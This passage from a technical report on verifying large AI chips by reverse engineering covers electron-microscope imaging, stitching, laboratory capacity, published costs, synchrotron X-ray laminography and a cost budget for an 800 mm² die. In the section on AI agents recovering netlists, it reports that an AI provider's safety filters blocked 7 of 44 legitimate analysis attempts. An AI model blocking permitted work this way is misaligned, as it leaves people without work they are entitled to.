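For metal layers, laboratories usually prefer to detect backscattered electrons, which bounce back from slightly below the surface. James explains that these give better contrast between materials and hide some of the damage from delayering. But they need a stronger beam and a longer dwell time, and the images are less sharp, which makes 6 nm gaps harder to see. TechInsights also takes two sets of images of the same region, one tuned to show wires and the other to show vias, which could double the imaging time for each metal layer.

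The tiles have to line up to within 3 nm, half the width of the gap, or a wire in one tile may join the wrong wire in the next. An ordinary microscope can't position the chip that accurately, so the stitching software has to find the exact shift from where the tiles overlap. James reports two tests of this software, both with tiles of 16,384 × 16,384 pixels.

| Tiles | Overlap | Ordinary processor (CPU) | Graphics processor (GPU) | Cloud |
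|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 60 pixels | 15 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 567 | 500 pixels | 33 hours | about 3 hours | 17 minutes |

The overlap in the second test was about eight times as wide, but each tile took 56 times as long on the CPU. An accurate stage can therefore save a lot of computing, because the tiles need less overlap. The German company Raith sells a microscope with such a stage. According to Raith's *Large-area 3D SEM imaging*, the microscope tracks the stage with lasers and joins images 100 micrometres wide to within 30 nm. That is still ten times the error James allows, but the software would only have to search a narrow strip.

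At the speeds in the second test, stitching one 800 mm² layer with 1 nm pixels would take 21 years on the CPU, nearly two years on the GPU and 66 days in the cloud. The narrower overlap would cut the cloud time to about 17 days. The work divides easily among processors, so a laboratory could shorten it further by renting more of them.

### How much of a die a customer pays for

James writes that a layer now takes tens of thousands of high-resolution images. That sounds like enough for a whole chip, but with 1 nm pixels each of the test tiles is only 16.4 micrometres wide. After allowing for a 500-pixel overlap, each tile adds about 0.00025 mm² of new surface:

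567 tiles ≈ 0.14 mm²

20,000 tiles ≈ 5 mm²

90,000 tiles ≈ 23 mm²

An 800 mm² layer would need about 3.2 million tiles, so "tens of thousands" would cover between 0.6% and 3% of it. This suggests that commercial jobs at recent nodes usually extract chosen blocks rather than a whole die of that size.

This inference depends on the pixel size. With 5 nm pixels, which may be enough for the wider wires near the top of the chip, 50,000 tiles would cover more than 300 mm². Many commercial chips are also far smaller than an AI processor, and a laboratory may well extract those whole.

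Customers often have no reason to pay for the extraction of more than a few blocks of a chip. A patent owner, for example, needs evidence only about the circuit in the patent. IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Detectives*, written when the smallest chip features were approaching 180 nm, describes a six-person team at the memory maker Micron that did "targeted circuit extractions" on selected parts of competitors' chips. The team hired an outside laboratory when it needed a full schematic.

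Academic projects are smaller still. Hepp and colleagues describe a typical workflow with up to 1,000 images per layer. With the same tiles and 1 nm pixels, 1,000 images would cover about a quarter of a square millimetre.

### What a complete job costs

TechInsights doesn't advertise prices, and the listing for its Japanese branch asks buyers to get in touch. The most detailed public account of a complete job is *项目实施报告* (2021), a project report by the Beijing company Cellixsoft (芯愿景), which extracted a whole chip for Zhengzhou University in autumn 2021. The report lists the staff, equipment and costs.

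The contract ran from 14 September to 20 October, a little over five weeks. Cellixsoft had planned four weeks, with two for delayering and imaging, one and a half for the netlist and half a week to organise it into a readable circuit. China's week-long National Day holiday probably explains most of the extra time. The company used two SEMs worth 3 million yuan each.

| Item | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|
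| Delayering and imaging (4 engineers) | 18,750 |
| Image processing (15 engineers) | 112,500 |
| Netlist extraction (30 engineers) | 175,000 |
| Circuit analysis (30 engineers) | 225,000 |
| Equipment depreciation | 113,000 |
| Software, consumables, power and rent | 75,000 |
| **Total** | **719,250** |

The total was about $110,000 at the time. This was the company's own cost, so the university presumably paid more. The figure is approximate because the company counted 2.5 weeks for every group of engineers, even though its schedule gave them different amounts of time.

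The 60 engineers who worked on the netlist and the circuit account for more than half of the cost. An inspector comparing layouts could avoid most of that work. The netlist engineers cost about 9,300 yuan (roughly $1,450) each for four weeks, and the same hours in Canada or Germany would cost several times as much.

The Zhengzhou chip's node isn't public, but the quality checks allow a rough estimate of its cell count. Cellixsoft's software raised 421,990 warnings about connections to power ports, all of which the engineers dismissed as harmless. If each logic cell has one or two of these ports, the chip had about 200,000 to 420,000 cells. Bochum's 28 nm chip had 1.5 million cells in less than 1 mm². At that density, an 800 mm² die would have about 1.2 billion cells, roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times as many as the Zhengzhou chip.

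The imaging schedule also suggests a small chip or an old node. Two microscopes running day and night for two weeks provide 672 hours of imaging. Even at the speed of the fast single-beam chip scanner described earlier, they would cover less than 10 mm² with 1 nm pixels in that time, across all layers combined.

Software does far more of the work on a large digital chip, so multiplying the labour by 3,000 would overestimate it. 財華香港網, a Hong Kong financial news site, reports that Cellixsoft's tools handle most of the analysis automatically for chips with millions of gates. Judging by the 60 engineers in Zhengzhou, plenty of manual work remained in 2021, but image recognition has improved a lot since then.

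The other published prices are even less useful for a large die. IEEE Spectrum gives $10,000 to $50,000 for a typical project and up to $250,000 for a full extraction lasting six months. Micron paid about $70,000 for a full schematic, and the head of its team estimated that doing it in-house would cost two to three times as much. These prices date from around 2000, so general inflation alone would nearly double them. Chips then had at most tens of millions of transistors, while a large AI die today has around 100 billion.

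A recent ReversePCB advertisement, *Professional IC Reverse Engineering & Technical Analysis*, offers netlist extraction in 2 to 12 weeks and full circuit extraction at advanced nodes from $50,000. A small vendor's starting price is weak evidence of what full circuit extraction would cost for a leading-edge processor.

There seems to be no public price for the full extraction of a large die at a recent node, whether in a contract award, a litigation budget or a laboratory's price list. Any estimate for an AI chip therefore has to be built up from equipment and labour costs.

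### Which laboratories work at recent nodes

Chips can conveniently be divided by transistor design. Around 2012, at about the 22 nm generation, chipmakers began producing FinFETs, in which the transistor's channel is raised into a thin fin and the gate wraps around three sides. In the newer gate-all-around design, which arrived around 2022, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

Academic reverse engineering has mostly covered older chips. Excluding work on chips older than 500 nm, Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers on chip reverse engineering that disclosed the node. Most dealt with nodes between 180 and 28 nm, which chipmakers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered FinFET nodes, and none covered gate-all-around transistors. Another 39 papers did not disclose the node.

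The table lists laboratories with public evidence of relevant work. The first three have worked at FinFET nodes or say they can.

| Laboratory | Country | Type | Newest node | Extent of public work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Canada | Commercial | 3 nm (company's claim) | Images of fine wiring in a Samsung phone processor |
| Cellixsoft | China | Commercial | 5 nm (company's claim) | Complete extraction of one chip at an undisclosed node |
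| Varioscale and L3Harris | United States | Equipment maker and defence contractor | 10 nm | Small areas of the three lowest metal layers |
| Ruhr University Bochum | Germany | University | 28 nm | One complete layer of dies of about 1 to 2 mm² |
| RESEC project | Germany | Industry, university and public research institute | 40 nm and below (goal) | Interim results on a test design |
| Battelle and US Air Force | United States | Contractor and government | 45 nm | Delayering of a 0.05 mm² module |

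RESEC is a government-funded project to build a complete reverse-engineering process. Its partners include the chipmaker Infineon, the Technical University of Munich, a Fraunhofer institute and Raith. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* (Lippmann, Bette and colleagues, 2022) presents interim results on a chip design with deliberately added malicious circuits. The partners have a strong combination of equipment and expertise, but the project's stated goal of working at 40 nm and below doesn't show that they have analysed a FinFET chip.

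Public sources therefore name three groups at FinFET nodes, in three countries. The four academic papers could add four more, or fewer if some of them come from the same groups. None of the three named groups seems to have published a complete netlist from a FinFET die, let alone from one of 800 mm².

The commercial claims are also hard to interpret. TSMC's 3 nm process uses FinFETs and Samsung's uses gate-all-around transistors, so TechInsights' claim of "down to 3 nm" could be true even if it has never extracted a gate-all-around circuit. Cellixsoft gives 5 nm as the smallest node it can "analyse", but its services range from package teardowns to circuit extraction, so a cross-section of a 5 nm chip would be enough to justify the claim.

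IEEE Spectrum notes that the research divisions of large chipmakers typically have the same kinds of equipment and expertise as the independent firms. Chipmakers need these to find faults in their own products, and a maker of 3 nm chips presumably has people who can delayer one. But an inspector could hardly ask a chipmaker to check samples from its own fab, and its competitors would have an interest in the result.

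### How much secrecy hides

There are probably more than three capable laboratories. Karadağ and colleagues write that reverse engineering is used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain assurance, where laboratories have good reasons not to publish. Their survey also left out technical reports, dissertations and papers in languages other than English. Some of the 39 papers with an undisclosed node may deal with FinFET chips.

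The United States is the clearest example. US intelligence presumably funded RAVEN, the 10 nm programme, because it wanted to use the results, and a defence laboratory may since have gone well beyond the published images. China has an equally obvious interest, and Cellixsoft may not be its most capable laboratory.

Commercial firms are discreet as well. According to IEEE Spectrum, the customers of Semiconductor Insights, then the largest independent laboratory, included 27 of the world's 30 biggest chipmakers and the US and Canadian governments. Most insisted on confidentiality, so a laboratory could have extracted a very large chip without anyone but the customer knowing.

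At least three laboratories can do some work at FinFET nodes, and there may be others we don't know about because of secrecy. This count is much weaker evidence about whether any laboratory can analyse a whole AI die. There may be none that can, because few customers would have needed the entire netlist of an 800 mm² processor.

A secret laboratory would also be of limited use to an international inspectorate. Its government would have to reveal what the laboratory can do, and the other parties would need to trust its results. They would probably want to watch the work or have an equally capable laboratory repeat it on another die from the same wafer.

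### What limits growth

Equipment is expensive, but its cost is probably not the hardest obstacle for governments to overcome. Raconteur reports that TechInsights has adapted multi-million-dollar machines normally used to manufacture chips. Cellixsoft says it has invested more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) in its laboratory over the years. These sums are small for a state that wants to verify an AI agreement, though large for a university.

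Trained staff may take longer to find. By Cellixsoft's accounts, the Zhengzhou job took about 200 person-weeks. If TechInsights' 200 engineers did nothing else for 46 weeks a year, they could finish about 46 such jobs a year. Cellixsoft had more than 1,000 employees in 2021, who could finish about 230 a year if all of them, including non-technical staff, did this work.

Cellixsoft's revenue gives a similar ceiling. The company took in 181 million yuan in 2020, including income from software and chip design, according to 芯愿景 (2025), a filing for a share listing. That would pay for about 250 jobs of this size at cost. All these ceilings are for a chip with a few hundred thousand cells. A large AI die would need much more microscope time and probably more labour, even with better software.

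New laboratories can't learn the methods from published papers alone. Karadağ and colleagues checked all 30 sets of software, images and other materials released with the papers they surveyed, and could reproduce the main results for only seven. Real images are scarce because publishing them can infringe the chip designer's rights. TechInsights has patented some of its delayering methods, and an experienced operator's feel for when to stop milling is hard to write down.

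Commercial demand may not produce much extra capacity either. Cellixsoft's annual profit fell from 133 million yuan in 2021 to 77 million in 2023, though this could have many causes. Jason Abt, TechInsights' chief technology officer, told Raconteur that fewer organisations would be able to do this work on their own as chips become more complex. TechInsights has a commercial interest in that prediction, but the industry has already consolidated. Chipworks, once one of the main independent laboratories, merged with TechInsights in 2016.

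An inspectorate could create demand by ordering a fixed number of analyses each year, but it would also have to settle some legal questions. According to IEEE Spectrum, US law allows people to reverse engineer chips they have bought, but laboratories refuse prototypes and stolen samples for fear of breaking trade-secret law. An inspector would often take dies straight from a fab, before anyone can buy them, so the agreement would have to authorise the analysis and protect the designer's secrets. Otherwise, the best-equipped commercial laboratories might turn the work down.

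## Imaging chips with synchrotron X-rays

X-rays pass through a chip, so a laboratory could in principle image every layer without removing any. That would avoid scratches, leftover metal and the risk of milling too far. The most developed method is ptychographic X-ray laminography, created by a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland and the University of Southern California.

### How the method works

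A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator in which magnets bend a beam of fast electrons, making the electrons give off X-rays. Each experimental station on the ring, or beamline, has its own X-ray beam and instruments. The X-ray beam must be coherent, meaning that its waves are in step, like those of a laser.

No available X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show a chip's smallest wires, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Ptychography instead uses software to compute the image from scattered X-rays. The beam lights up a spot a few micrometres wide, the metal inside the chip scatters the X-rays, and a detector several metres behind the chip records the resulting diffraction pattern. A motorised stage then moves the chip by less than the width of the spot, so that the next spot overlaps the last one. Each part of the chip therefore contributes to several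 patterns, and the software searches for an image that fits them all.

Each scan produces a flat image in which the chip's layers overlap. The stage then turns the chip slightly and the scan is repeated, until the chip has turned a full circle. Software combines the views into a three-dimensional image that separates the layers, much as a hospital CT scanner does.

In an ordinary CT scan, though, the object turns edge-on to the beam. A chip 10 mm wide would block it, because the X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, as Levi and Aeppli (2022) explain in *The Naked Chip*. Laminography gets round this by tilting the chip. In the Swiss instrument that Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues (2020) describe in *LamNI*, the axis of rotation is at 61° to the beam, so the X-rays always cross the chip at the same slant:

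path through the chip = thickness ÷ cos 61° ≈ 2 × thickness

The tilt leaves out some viewing angles, which makes the image less sharp vertically than horizontally. The team recovered part of the missing information from what they knew about the chip's materials. The loss probably matters most for the thin layers next to the transistors.

### Results on real chips

The team cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide from a 22 nm Intel processor that cost about $50 in a shop. The cylinder was narrow enough for X-rays to pass through from every side. In 2017 they published a three-dimensional image of its wiring with a resolution of about 15 nm.

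In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (2019), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues switched to laminography and a chip made on a 16 nm process. The chip measured 2.5 × 2.5 mm, and they polished its silicon down to 20 micrometres. They scanned a square 0.3 mm wide at a resolution of 500 nm, then zoomed in on a circle 40 micrometres across at 18.9 nm. The second scan consisted of 2,872 views at 67 seconds each, which took about 53 hours.

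The team also compared the images with the chip's layout file (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020, *Chip Scan*). Software traced part of the lowest metal layer and got all the connections in that part right. The team then put a fake wiring pattern into the layout file, much as the Bochum group later did with logic cells, and the software found it. The team did not report how many false alarms there were, so this is weaker evidence than the Bochum tests.

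The resolution record fell to 4 nm in 2024. The Swiss researchers had found that their X-ray beam wobbled slightly, which blurred long exposures. They switched to bursts of short exposures and used software to add up those in which the beam was in the same place. However, the sample was a piece of chip less than 5 micrometres across, which they had cut out with an ion beam. This was ordinary tomography again, and there seems to be no laminography result at 4 nm.

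### Hours per square millimetre

Holler and colleagues give 60 hours for the whole close-up scan in 2019:

π × (0.02 mm)² ≈ 0.00126 mm²

60 hours ÷ 0.00126 mm² ≈ 48,000 hours per mm²

Data collection for the 2024 image took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The sample was so small that, at the same rate, a square millimetre would take at least two million hours.

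*Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) reports a much faster scan at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The Argonne team imaged a chip area 20 micrometres wide in about a minute. They also tilted and rotated the chip, but their microscope uses a lens to image the whole area at once, so the method isn't ptychography.

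| Scan | Resolution | Area | Time | Hours per mm² | Time for an 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss overview, 2019 | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | 330 | 30 years |
| Swiss close-up, 2019 | 18.9 nm | 40 µm circle | 60 hours | 48,000 | 4,400 years |
| Swiss record, 2024 | 4 nm | under 5 µm across | 40 hours | over 2,000,000 | over 180,000 years |
| Argonne lens microscope, 2025 | 50 nm | 20 × 20 µm | 1 minute | 42 | 3.8 years |

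The X-ray times cover all the layers at once, while the electron-microscope times are for a single layer. Dividing the 2019 close-up's imaging time by 25 surfaces gives about 1,900 hours per square millimetre per surface, compared with 37 hours for the Bochum group's 28 nm chip. A multi-beam SEM would need about 25 days to image all 25 surfaces of an 800 mm² die with 3.5 nm pixels.

Of the four scans in the table, only the Argonne scan comes anywhere near a practical time for a whole die, but its 50 nm resolution is too coarse to show the 6 nm gaps between the finest wires in James's Samsung processor. Only the slowest scan could show those gaps.

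Sharper images need far more X-rays. Holler and colleagues expect that 10,000 times as many X-rays would improve the resolution from 19 nm to 2 nm in the same time. This fits a rule in which the required exposure grows with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, since (19 ÷ 2)⁴ is about 8,100. By the same rule, going from 50 nm to 5 nm would take 10,000 times the exposure.

The rule doesn't fit every scan. The 2019 close-up was 26 times sharper than the overview but took only about 140 times as long per square millimetre. Presumably the overview spent much of its time moving the chip. If so, better mechanics could speed up coarse scans without a brighter beam.

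### What brighter synchrotrons were supposed to deliver

Holler and colleagues based their forecast of a 10,000-fold gain on three improvements. A new arrangement of magnets in the ring would make the beam 100 times brighter. Mirrors that accept a wider band of X-ray wavelengths would multiply the gain by 10, and focusing with mirrors instead of patterned plates would multiply it by another 10.

Even with this gain, a complete fine scan of a large die would be slow. The team predicted that it would allow 1 mm² to be imaged at 50 nm resolution in under 30 hours. At that rate, 800 mm² could take up to 2.7 years. Levi and Aeppli predicted that 1 cm² could be imaged at 250 nm in under 30 hours, or 800 mm² in up to ten days. At 250 nm, an inspector could see the thick upper wiring and perhaps the outlines of large blocks, but not the logic.

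Dividing the 2019 close-up time by 10,000 gives about five months for an 800 mm² die at 19 nm. The team's own forecast for 50 nm was more cautious, perhaps because it allowed for time lost between exposures.

A team at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), working in a US research programme, aimed to image a square centimetre at a resolution below 10 nm within 25 days, according to ISI's *In the News*. That is 6 hours per square millimetre. The 2019 close-up was 8,000 times slower and had about half the resolution.

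### What the upgrades had achieved by 2026

The Swiss Light Source, PSI's synchrotron, shut down in 2023 for a rebuild. The design paper, *SLS-2*, predicted about 40 times as much coherent X-ray light for work like this, and Physics Today reported that the 40-hour scan could in theory shrink to one hour. By the same calculation as before, scanning an 800 mm² die at 4 nm would still take more than 4,000 years.

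The rebuilt ring produced its first beam in January 2025, and *Commissioning and First Operation of SLS 2.0* (Keil, 2025) gave April 2026 as the planned start for outside users. The cSAXS beamline, which set both chip records, was not ready. The Paul Scherrer Institute has postponed installing the beamline's mirrors and lists its coherent X-ray output as still to be determined. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, January 2026) still described the high X-ray power there as an expectation. The 40-fold gain may well be achieved, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it on a chip.

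Argonne is further along. The US Department of Energy declared the $815 million upgrade of Argonne's Advanced Photon Source complete in early 2026 (Photonics Online, *Argonne Celebrates Successful Completion Of The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade*, 2026). The beams are up to 500 times brighter than before, according to Vogt in *The Upgraded APS*, but the lens microscope became only 5 to 10 times faster. The Argonne team wasn't trying to set a speed record, and they now spend more time aligning each sample by hand than scanning it.

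Ptychography at Argonne should gain more. In *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a detector that takes 20,000 frames a second to scan battery particles about 10 micrometres across in a few minutes. If a chip sample of that size took five minutes, a square millimetre would take around 1,000 hours. That is far less than 48,000 hours, but an 800 mm² die would still take almost a century.

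Argonne's new PtychoProbe beamline is worth following. According to the Advanced Photon Source's *PtychoProbe at 33-ID*, it should scan a thousand times faster than the older beamlines there and reach a resolution down to 1 nm. It was still awaiting commissioning in September 2025, when Preissner (2025) presented *The PtychoProbe at the new APS*. In *The PtychoProbe Beamline*, Rose, Deng and colleagues expected to open it to users in mid-2026. They mention maps of 10 × 10 mm, but only in two dimensions, so all of a chip's layers would overlap. *High-speed and large field-of-view imaging via X-ray fly-scan ptychography* describes an earlier two-dimensional image made at Argonne by ptychography, which covered 0.33 mm² of a chip and showed details of about 38 nm.

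Beijing's new synchrotron, the High Energy Photon Source, has made progress with mirror optics, the last of the three predicted improvements. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports ptychography at better than 8 nm using focusing mirrors. This improves resolution but doesn't show how long it would take to image a die.

Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues on the Swiss team write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale microchip inspection. They propose to save time by exploiting a chip's flat, regular layers, which may let the software work from fewer measurements than it would need for an arbitrary object.

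### What happens to the die

An inspector should assume that a die won't work again after laminography, although physicists call the method non-destructive because the layers stay in place. The laboratory has to take the die out of its package and, for the Swiss method, polish away nearly all of the silicon underneath. The Argonne chip was 0.2 mm thick, so a lens microscope may need less thinning. Strong X-rays can also deform a chip slightly, and the Argonne team saw heat and radiation damage in some samples.

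A large AI die would probably need cutting as well. The Swiss instrument can scan 12 × 12 mm, so the laboratory would have to saw a die 28 mm wide into nine pieces and lose a strip of circuit along every cut. PtychoProbe can image samples up to 3 mm across in three dimensions, so the same die would have to be cut into about 180 pieces.

Losing one die matters little to an inspector, so the more important advantage of X-ray imaging is that the same die can be scanned again. A laboratory that another government trusts could repeat the measurement, which is impossible after delayering. If the X-ray image showed something odd, a laboratory could presumably still delayer that spot and examine it with an electron microscope.

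### Beam time as a limit

Nobody seems to have published a count of the beamlines that can do this work. Levi and Aeppli describe the Swiss Light Source as one of the 15 brightest sources of coherent X-rays, which gives a rough idea of the number of facilities. Most beamlines at these facilities serve other purposes, and LamNI is unusual because it was designed for large, flat samples such as chips.

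On a generous assumption, 15 facilities would each give an inspectorate one suitable beamline for 5,000 hours a year, for a total of 75,000 hours. At the Argonne speed, the inspectorate could scan about two 800 mm² dies a year at 50 nm. At the speed of the 2019 close-up, it could scan only 1.6 mm² a year. If every beamline achieved the full 10,000-fold gain over the 2019 speed, it could scan about 20 dies a year at 19 nm.

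The way synchrotrons allot time also suits inspections poorly. At PSI, scientists submit proposals in response to a call, a committee reviews them, and the beamline staff have to confirm that the experiment is feasible. An inspector with a suspicious die couldn't wait for the next call, so an agreement would have to reserve time in advance. It would also need a backup synchrotron in another country, since the Swiss rebuild stopped the beam for 15 months.

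An inspectorate could pay for its own beamline. Gabriel Aeppli, one of the method's developers, predicted that chipmakers would invest readily if the method succeeded, according to *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*. Sharing a beamline with industry would be cheaper, but its users might include the chipmakers under inspection.

Spot checks would be a much better use of the time. The 800 random squares suggested earlier for an electron microscope could be much smaller with X-rays, because the chance of hitting an undeclared block depends almost entirely on the number of squares, not their size. Scanning 800 squares of 20 micrometres, the size Argonne used, would take 13 hours at a minute each. If aligning the die at each spot took another ten minutes, the whole check would take about six days.

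This would work only if a 20-micrometre view at 50 nm is enough to show that the circuit differs from the layout file. That seems plausible for a completely different block, whose middle and upper wiring would look different, but not for a few altered logic cells. The Argonne team hasn't yet tried to scan many places on one large die, although they plan to stitch neighbouring scans together and automate the alignment.

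## A time and cost budget for one large AI chip

An inspectorate can estimate the cost of completely analysing a large AI die from microscope speeds, equipment prices and wages. The estimate here assumes a die of 800 mm², close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure (26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm²). It also assumes 30 surfaces to image, which would correspond to about 15 metal layers, the vias between them and the transistors, though the number of layers varies between products.

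### Imaging time

imaging time = surfaces × area ÷ pixel area ÷ pixel rate

This budget uses ZEISS's imaging rates for the two multi-beam microscopes described earlier, which are about 1.4 trillion pixels an hour for the older one and about three trillion for the newer one.

| Pixel width | Speed | Images | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 nm | 6 hours per cm² | 2 petabytes | 60 days |
| 3.5 nm | 3 hours per cm² | 2 petabytes | 30 days |
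| 1 nm | Same pixel rate as the first row | 24 petabytes | 2 years |
| 1 nm | 3 terabytes an hour | 24 petabytes | 11 months |

Pixels of 3.5 nm are probably too coarse to separate the finest wires. The times for 1 nm pixels assume that a multi-beam microscope can take sharp images at that setting without slowing down, which nobody seems to have shown.

A laboratory doesn't need 1 nm pixels everywhere, though. Suppose it uses them for the eight lowest surfaces (the transistors, their contacts, and three metal layers with their vias) and 3.5 nm pixels for the other 22. At the newer microscope's speed, each fine surface takes 11 days and each coarse one about a day:

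8 × 11 days + 22 × 1 day = 110 days

This cuts the 11 months of imaging by two-thirds and reduces the image data to 7.8 petabytes. Using 10 nm pixels on the top ten surfaces would save only another eight days, because imaging the eight fine surfaces takes four-fifths of the time.

These are the manufacturer's speeds, and long jobs can run much more slowly. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, report that a 61-beam version took 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human brain. ZEISS puts the images at 1,400 terabytes:

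1,400 terabytes ÷ (326 × 24 hours) ≈ 0.18 terabytes an hour

The company quotes up to one terabyte an hour for that version, so the project averaged less than a fifth of the top speed. A chip with 30 surfaces should cause fewer interruptions than the brain, which arrived as thousands of thin slices. Half the quoted speed therefore seems a reasonable planning figure, and at that rate the work would take 220 days.

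Several microscopes can shorten the wait if the laboratory has several dies of the same design. With ten of each, eight microscopes could each image one fine surface while the other two imaged 11 coarse surfaces each. Imaging would then take about 22 days instead of 220. The total microscope hours stay the same, but operators have more delayering to do because they have to strip every die to the right depth. If they reach the fine surfaces from the back and the coarse ones from the top, they have to expose 69 surfaces instead of 30.

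### Delayering and ruined dies

Delayering times for a die this large do not seem to have been published. At two days per surface, including cleaning and checks, delayering would add 60 days. The microscope is idle during that time unless the laboratory has another die to image. If the laboratory alternated between two dies, it could reduce the time per die from 280 days towards 220.

If an operator exposes each surface cleanly 95% of the time, the laboratory should expect to ruin about 1.6 dies over 30 surfaces. If replacing each one means stripping a fresh die halfway down, which takes a month, the losses add about 47 days. Dirty patches also need rescanning, so adding a quarter to the 280 days seems a fair allowance, for a total of 350 days.

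### What a day on the line costs

Collins and colleagues put the 61-beam microscope at about $4 million. A 91-beam model presumably costs more, and a laboratory needs other equipment as well. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge asked for £15.2 million (about $20 million) to equip a brain-mapping project, with a multi-beam SEM as the main instrument.

The price of a machine that can delayer 800 mm² is harder to find. The nearest official figure is €5.5 million, from University College Cork's *Supply, Delivery and Installation of a Transmission Electron Microscopy (TEM) Suite* (2026), a contract for two transmission microscopes and one SEM with an ion beam. That price covers all three instruments, and the one with the ion beam is made for small areas.

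An analysis line might therefore cost $10 million to $30 million, with $20 million as a middle figure. If the equipment lasts five years and servicing costs 10% of the purchase price each year, a $20 million line costs $6 million a year.

As a rough guide to wages, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign charges outside users of its microscopes $93.69 for staff time, apparently per hour. At that rate, five operators working 1,800 hours a year each cost $840,000 a year in total. With wages included, the line costs about $18,750 a day, excluding the building.

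These daily costs assume that the line is always busy. If it runs only half the year, each day of analysis costs twice as much.

### Computing and storage

Hard disks cost about $11 per terabyte in 2023, according to Collins and colleagues. Disks for two copies of the 7.8 petabytes would cost about $172,000, and the laboratory could reuse them once nobody needs the images.

Stitching costs depend on how far the tiles overlap. James gives times for a processor running four threads. At five cents per thread-hour, a plausible price for rented computing, stitching one fine surface costs about $600 with the narrow overlap and $37,000 with the wide one. For the whole die, the cost rises from roughly $6,000 to $360,000, so positioning the sample accurately enough to use the narrow overlap pays for itself.

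Segmentation is probably cheaper than wide-overlap stitching. If a graphics processor handles 100 million pixels a second and rents for $3 an hour, segmenting the whole die would cost about $65,000. The speed and the rental price are both guesses, but if the total were ten times higher, it would add less than $600,000 to the budget.

### Expert correction and the dispute over automation

At the false-alarm rate in the Bochum group's 28 nm test, each surface would produce about 300,000 false alarms, and 30 surfaces would produce nine million. Clearing them at ten seconds each would take an analyst 25,000 hours, or 14 working years, and cost $2.3 million. At a minute each, it would cost $14 million.

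The Bochum group had a layout file, and tracing a broken wire without one could take much longer. Cellixsoft spent about $27,000 on netlist engineers for its Zhengzhou job. Scaled to the number of cells on a large AI die, that cost becomes $80 million to $160 million. Even the one-minute estimate therefore relies on much better software than Cellixsoft had in 2021.

Karadağ and colleagues expect manual correction to remain unavoidable. Results from late 2026 show that AI can already do much of the work after the netlist. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) split a netlist into small pieces and had AI agents rewrite each as readable code. A formal checker then proved that the code behaved exactly like the gates.

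The method succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and design, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. The largest design, part of a processor, had 20,794 gates. One of two attempts on it succeeded, and the median model cost was about $25. At that rate, 1.2 billion cells would cost $1.5 million. The real cost could be far lower because an AI processor contains many copies of the same core. However, the proofs get harder as designs grow, and the final check covers the whole design.

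Agents can also recover the netlist when they have a clean layout file. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layout of a small accelerator with about 1,900 gates. In under ten minutes, the model produced a working description that matched the original in every one of more than 250,000 simulated cycles. It detected that some wires had nothing driving them, traced this to a metal layer its own software had missed, and fixed the mistake. Checking for undriven wires could also find breaks caused by bad images.

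The agents were less reliable at finding faults. In one task they had to find eight deliberate defects in a 2,072-cell design, and hidden checks measured how thorough their tests were. Of 29 failed attempts, 26 missed at least one of ten hidden faulty versions. The AI provider's safety filters also stopped 7 of 44 attempts by one model, so an inspectorate would need to arrange access in advance.

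A recovered circuit can pass a test and still be wrong. *Results from the ASIC puzzle*, by the trading firm Jane Street, describes a 2026 contest to work out what a small chip does from its layout file. One entrant's simulation reproduced the supplied example perfectly, even though it had every cell of one type wrong. The entrant found the mistake by running a second simulator on other inputs.

All of this work starts from a perfect layout or netlist, but a laboratory has to reconstruct the netlist from photographs with dust on them. If a speck is mistaken for a connection between two wires, a formal proof will verify the wrong circuit.

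There is less evidence about correcting the images themselves. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that a segmentation model trained on 5,000 artificial chip images did better on real images than one trained on 350 real images. This could save a lot of hand labelling, but all the real images came from one smart-card chip. The images used to score the models were also labelled by software that was only 86% accurate on one type of layer, so the scores partly measure agreement with that software.

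Brain mapping is a closer comparison because its researchers have long had to correct automated tracing on a huge scale. Wellcome, a British research charity, estimates that correcting the map of one mouse brain by hand might take 100,000 person-years. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a model on past corrections and found that it could deliver 90% of the value of one correction task at 80% lower cost. Collins and colleagues cite RoboEM, a system that cost 400 times less than manual work of similar accuracy. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts that costs will keep falling but says that software alone may never remove the need for people.

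Chip wiring should be easier to trace than nerve cells because it is regular and follows known design rules, so cutting correction work by 90% seems achievable. Karadağ and colleagues are probably right that some manual work will remain, but they give no reason to expect it to stay expensive.

However, fast microscopes could make correction harder. The ZEISS machines detect secondary electrons, which come from the surface of the sample. In James's comparison, these show more of the debris between the wires than backscattered electrons do. Dealing with the extra false alarms may therefore use up some of the time saved on imaging.

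### The total for the first die

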